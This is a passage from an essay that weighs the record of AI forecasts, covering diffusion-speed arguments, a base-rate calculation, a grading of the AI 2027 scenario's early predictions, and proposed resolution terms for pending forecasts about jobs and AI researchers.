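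Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI can do a lot but expect its economic effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. They think the last step determines how quickly the effects arrive. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because replacing the steam engine with an electric motor did little until owners had reorganised the building, workflow and staff around it.

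They also think the need for real-world experience limits AI's abilities. A company cannot learn how its system fails in hospitals until hospitals use it, but hospitals will not use it widely until it is safe. Waymo's years of gradual expansion fit this description well.

Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project replied later that year that doctors, lawyers and programmers had taken up chatbots very quickly, without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. They also pointed out that AI research needs almost no diffusion, because the companies that build the AI would be its first users and could put a better AI researcher to work on the day they finished it.

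Evidence since then partly supports both sides. Adoption has been faster than forecasters expected. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4 percent. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. But only 15 percent of American workers used AI daily in May 2026, according to Metaculus, and Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

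Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against forecasts of rapid economic growth or mass unemployment by a particular year. It has little bearing on the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Whether it applies to the changes predicted to follow depends on Tadepalli's question of whether AI that excels at AI research could master other work without years of outside data. If it could, it might also help firms reorganise around it, but if it could not, the pace of change would again depend on hospitals and factories.

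### An illustrative update

A simple calculation shows how much the record can move an estimate. Suppose someone collects 20 forecasts that machines would soon take over some kind of work, and 2 came true on time. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next such forecast will come true by adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss:

(2 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 3/22 ≈ 14%

The rule treats the 20 forecasts as independent, which they rarely are. When Ford, Lyft and Tesla promised driverless cars within a few years, they were relying on much the same idea about how fast the software would improve. Suppose the 20 forecasts came from only 5 independent waves of optimism, and one wave turned out to be justified:

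(1 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 2/7 ≈ 29%

The estimate doubles without any new information about machines, and it also becomes more uncertain. Under the rule's assumption that every success rate was equally plausible at the start, the 90 percent range for the true rate is about 4 to 27 percent in the first case and 5 to 52 percent in the second.

Suppose AI's recent progress is five times as likely if the new forecast is right as if it is wrong. Multiplying the odds by five raises a starting probability of 14 percent to 44 percent, and one of 29 percent to 67 percent. Two people who agree on all the facts could therefore disagree about whether the forecast will probably come true, only because one counted forecasts and the other counted waves.

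All these inputs are invented, and real ones would be harder to agree on. Amodei's forecast about code at Anthropic came true 8 to 12 months late, so it is a miss under the strict rule even though it was close enough for most practical purposes. If two of the 18 misses were that close and we counted them as hits, the first estimate would rise from 14 to 23 percent.

Given this record, an expert's confidence alone does not justify assigning a 90 percent probability to a forecast of transformative AI. But a few dozen overlapping cases cannot justify a probability of 2 percent either. A forecaster with good direct evidence about AI's current progress should give that evidence more weight than the base rate.

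### How the AI 2027 scenario has done so far

Another approach is to check the early parts of a long forecast before the rest can be checked. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and their medians were somewhat later.

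AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares actual progress in 2025 with the pace predicted in the group's own scenario. It estimates a relative pace for each quantity and concludes that progress overall was roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted.

| Prediction | Scenario | Reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
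| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives 75 percent of the predicted pace, but the forecasters averaged by category so that computing power would not dominate. The length of coding tasks AI could complete grew at either 104 or 66 percent of the predicted pace, because the graph they originally published contained an error. They judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace, though one of these, that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, was fairly safe in April 2025.

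In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate in August to between 70 and 90 percent. The rise is not entirely due to faster progress, because they had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They also acknowledge some clear misses. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as the scenario predicted it would, and a survey measure of how much the public thought about AI had not changed.

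*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* is a self-assessment, which calls for some suspicion, but it gives the numbers and the mistakes. Although progress ran at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the scenario was closer than most forecasts from the same period, and Todd counts it among the most accurate. Models that gave later dates also had failures. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong copy quotes Scott Alexander on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which put transformative AI at around 2050. Alexander says the model predicted spending on data centres well but badly underestimated improvements in algorithms, which he puts at 200 percent a year.

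A good score for 2025 does not test the scenario's central claim, that AI will speed up AI research so much that progress explodes. The first real evidence on that claim came from METR in November. Lifland and colleagues interpreted it as showing that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Three months earlier, the chance of this happening so soon was less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

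Their dates have also moved a great deal. They became later during 2025, but then Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August his median was November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030, and he gave a 10 percent chance that it would take until after October 2070. In November both thought that an even harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, would probably be reached in 2027. It is reasonable to revise a forecast on new evidence, but a date that can move by more than two years in three months should have a wide range around it.

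### Forecasts that are not yet due

Several prominent forecasts will fall due in the next few years. Anthropic officially predicts "powerful AI", roughly a system more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives a version of this prediction precise enough to judge and puts its probability at about 6 percent, but puts the probability of AI at least that capable within ten years above 50 percent. Three forecasts about professions also need precise versions and probabilities before anyone knows the results.

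#### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent in the next one to five years, which puts the final deadline at May 2030. This is a claim about displacement, and "could" doesn't specify a probability. A miss would give him a Brier score of 0.04 if he meant a 20 percent chance and 0.25 if he meant a 50 percent chance.

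US statistics have no category for entry-level jobs, so age has to stand in for it. Reasonable terms would be:

> The answer is yes if, between the year to May 2025 and the year to May 2030, the share of Americans aged 22 to 27 who work in business and financial, computer, legal or office-support occupations falls by at least 50 percent, and the share who work in all other occupations falls by less than 25 percent. Both shares are measured by the government's monthly household survey.

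The second condition prevents a general recession from counting as automation. The unemployment forecast needs a separate ruling, and it counts as correct if the official rate reaches 10 percent in any month up to May 2030. If officials reclassify occupations, the judge should convert the new figures back to the 2025 categories, as Metaculus does for its own questions.

Amodei's forecast requires jobs across a large part of the economy to fall by half in five years, or about 13 percent a year. In payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a relative fall of 13 to 16 percent among young workers in the most exposed occupations, but over nearly three years. One Metaculus forecaster points out that jobs processing photographs took five years to fall by half, from 2010 to 2015, when digital cameras had already made the work almost obsolete. Amodei's forecast therefore looks unlikely to come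 true on time, though not impossible if AI improves as fast as Lifland and colleagues expect.

#### Most tasks of lawyers and accountants

In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks. He said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, referring to the computer work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people. The 18 months end in August 2027.

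"Will be fully automated" could mean that AI will be able to do the tasks alone or that it will be doing them. The two readings need separate terms:

> To settle the capability question, a judge draws 200 tasks at random from the computer tasks that O*NET lists for the four occupations. AI on sale by 31 August 2027 gets the same files as an employee and no other help. The answer is yes if experienced practitioners, without knowing which work is which, rate the AI's work at least as good as the employee's on more than 100 tasks. The answer to the adoption question is yes if a representative survey of the four occupations in September 2027 finds that AI completes more than half of such tasks without a person doing or checking them.

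Suleyman's forecast has a real chance of coming true as a claim about what AI can do, but very little chance as a claim about how much people will use it, because so few people used AI even once a day in May 2026. Newspapers will probably report a single verdict in August 2027, and it will probably be about jobs, which Suleyman did not mention in his forecast.

#### AI researchers

The forecast that AI will surpass human AI researchers is also about a profession. In 2016, the median AI researcher gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do that job within 50 years. If Lifland and colleagues are right, that estimate was almost 40 years too late.

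Their definition is hard to apply because it concerns what a company would prefer, and no company will fire its researchers to find out. OpenAI's question to its staff suggests a practical substitute:

The question resolves Yes if, by 31 December 2027, an outside evaluator confidentially surveys the senior researchers at a leading AI company and finds that more than half would rather the company kept its AI and lost all its human researchers, themselves included, than had the best researchers in the world and no AI. It is void if a government order or an agreement between companies halts training of the most advanced models for more than three months before that date.

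Researchers may be reluctant to give an answer that puts their own jobs at risk, so the evaluator should also ask them how much of their staff and computing power they would give up to keep the AI. Even if the forecast fails, their answers would show whether it came close.
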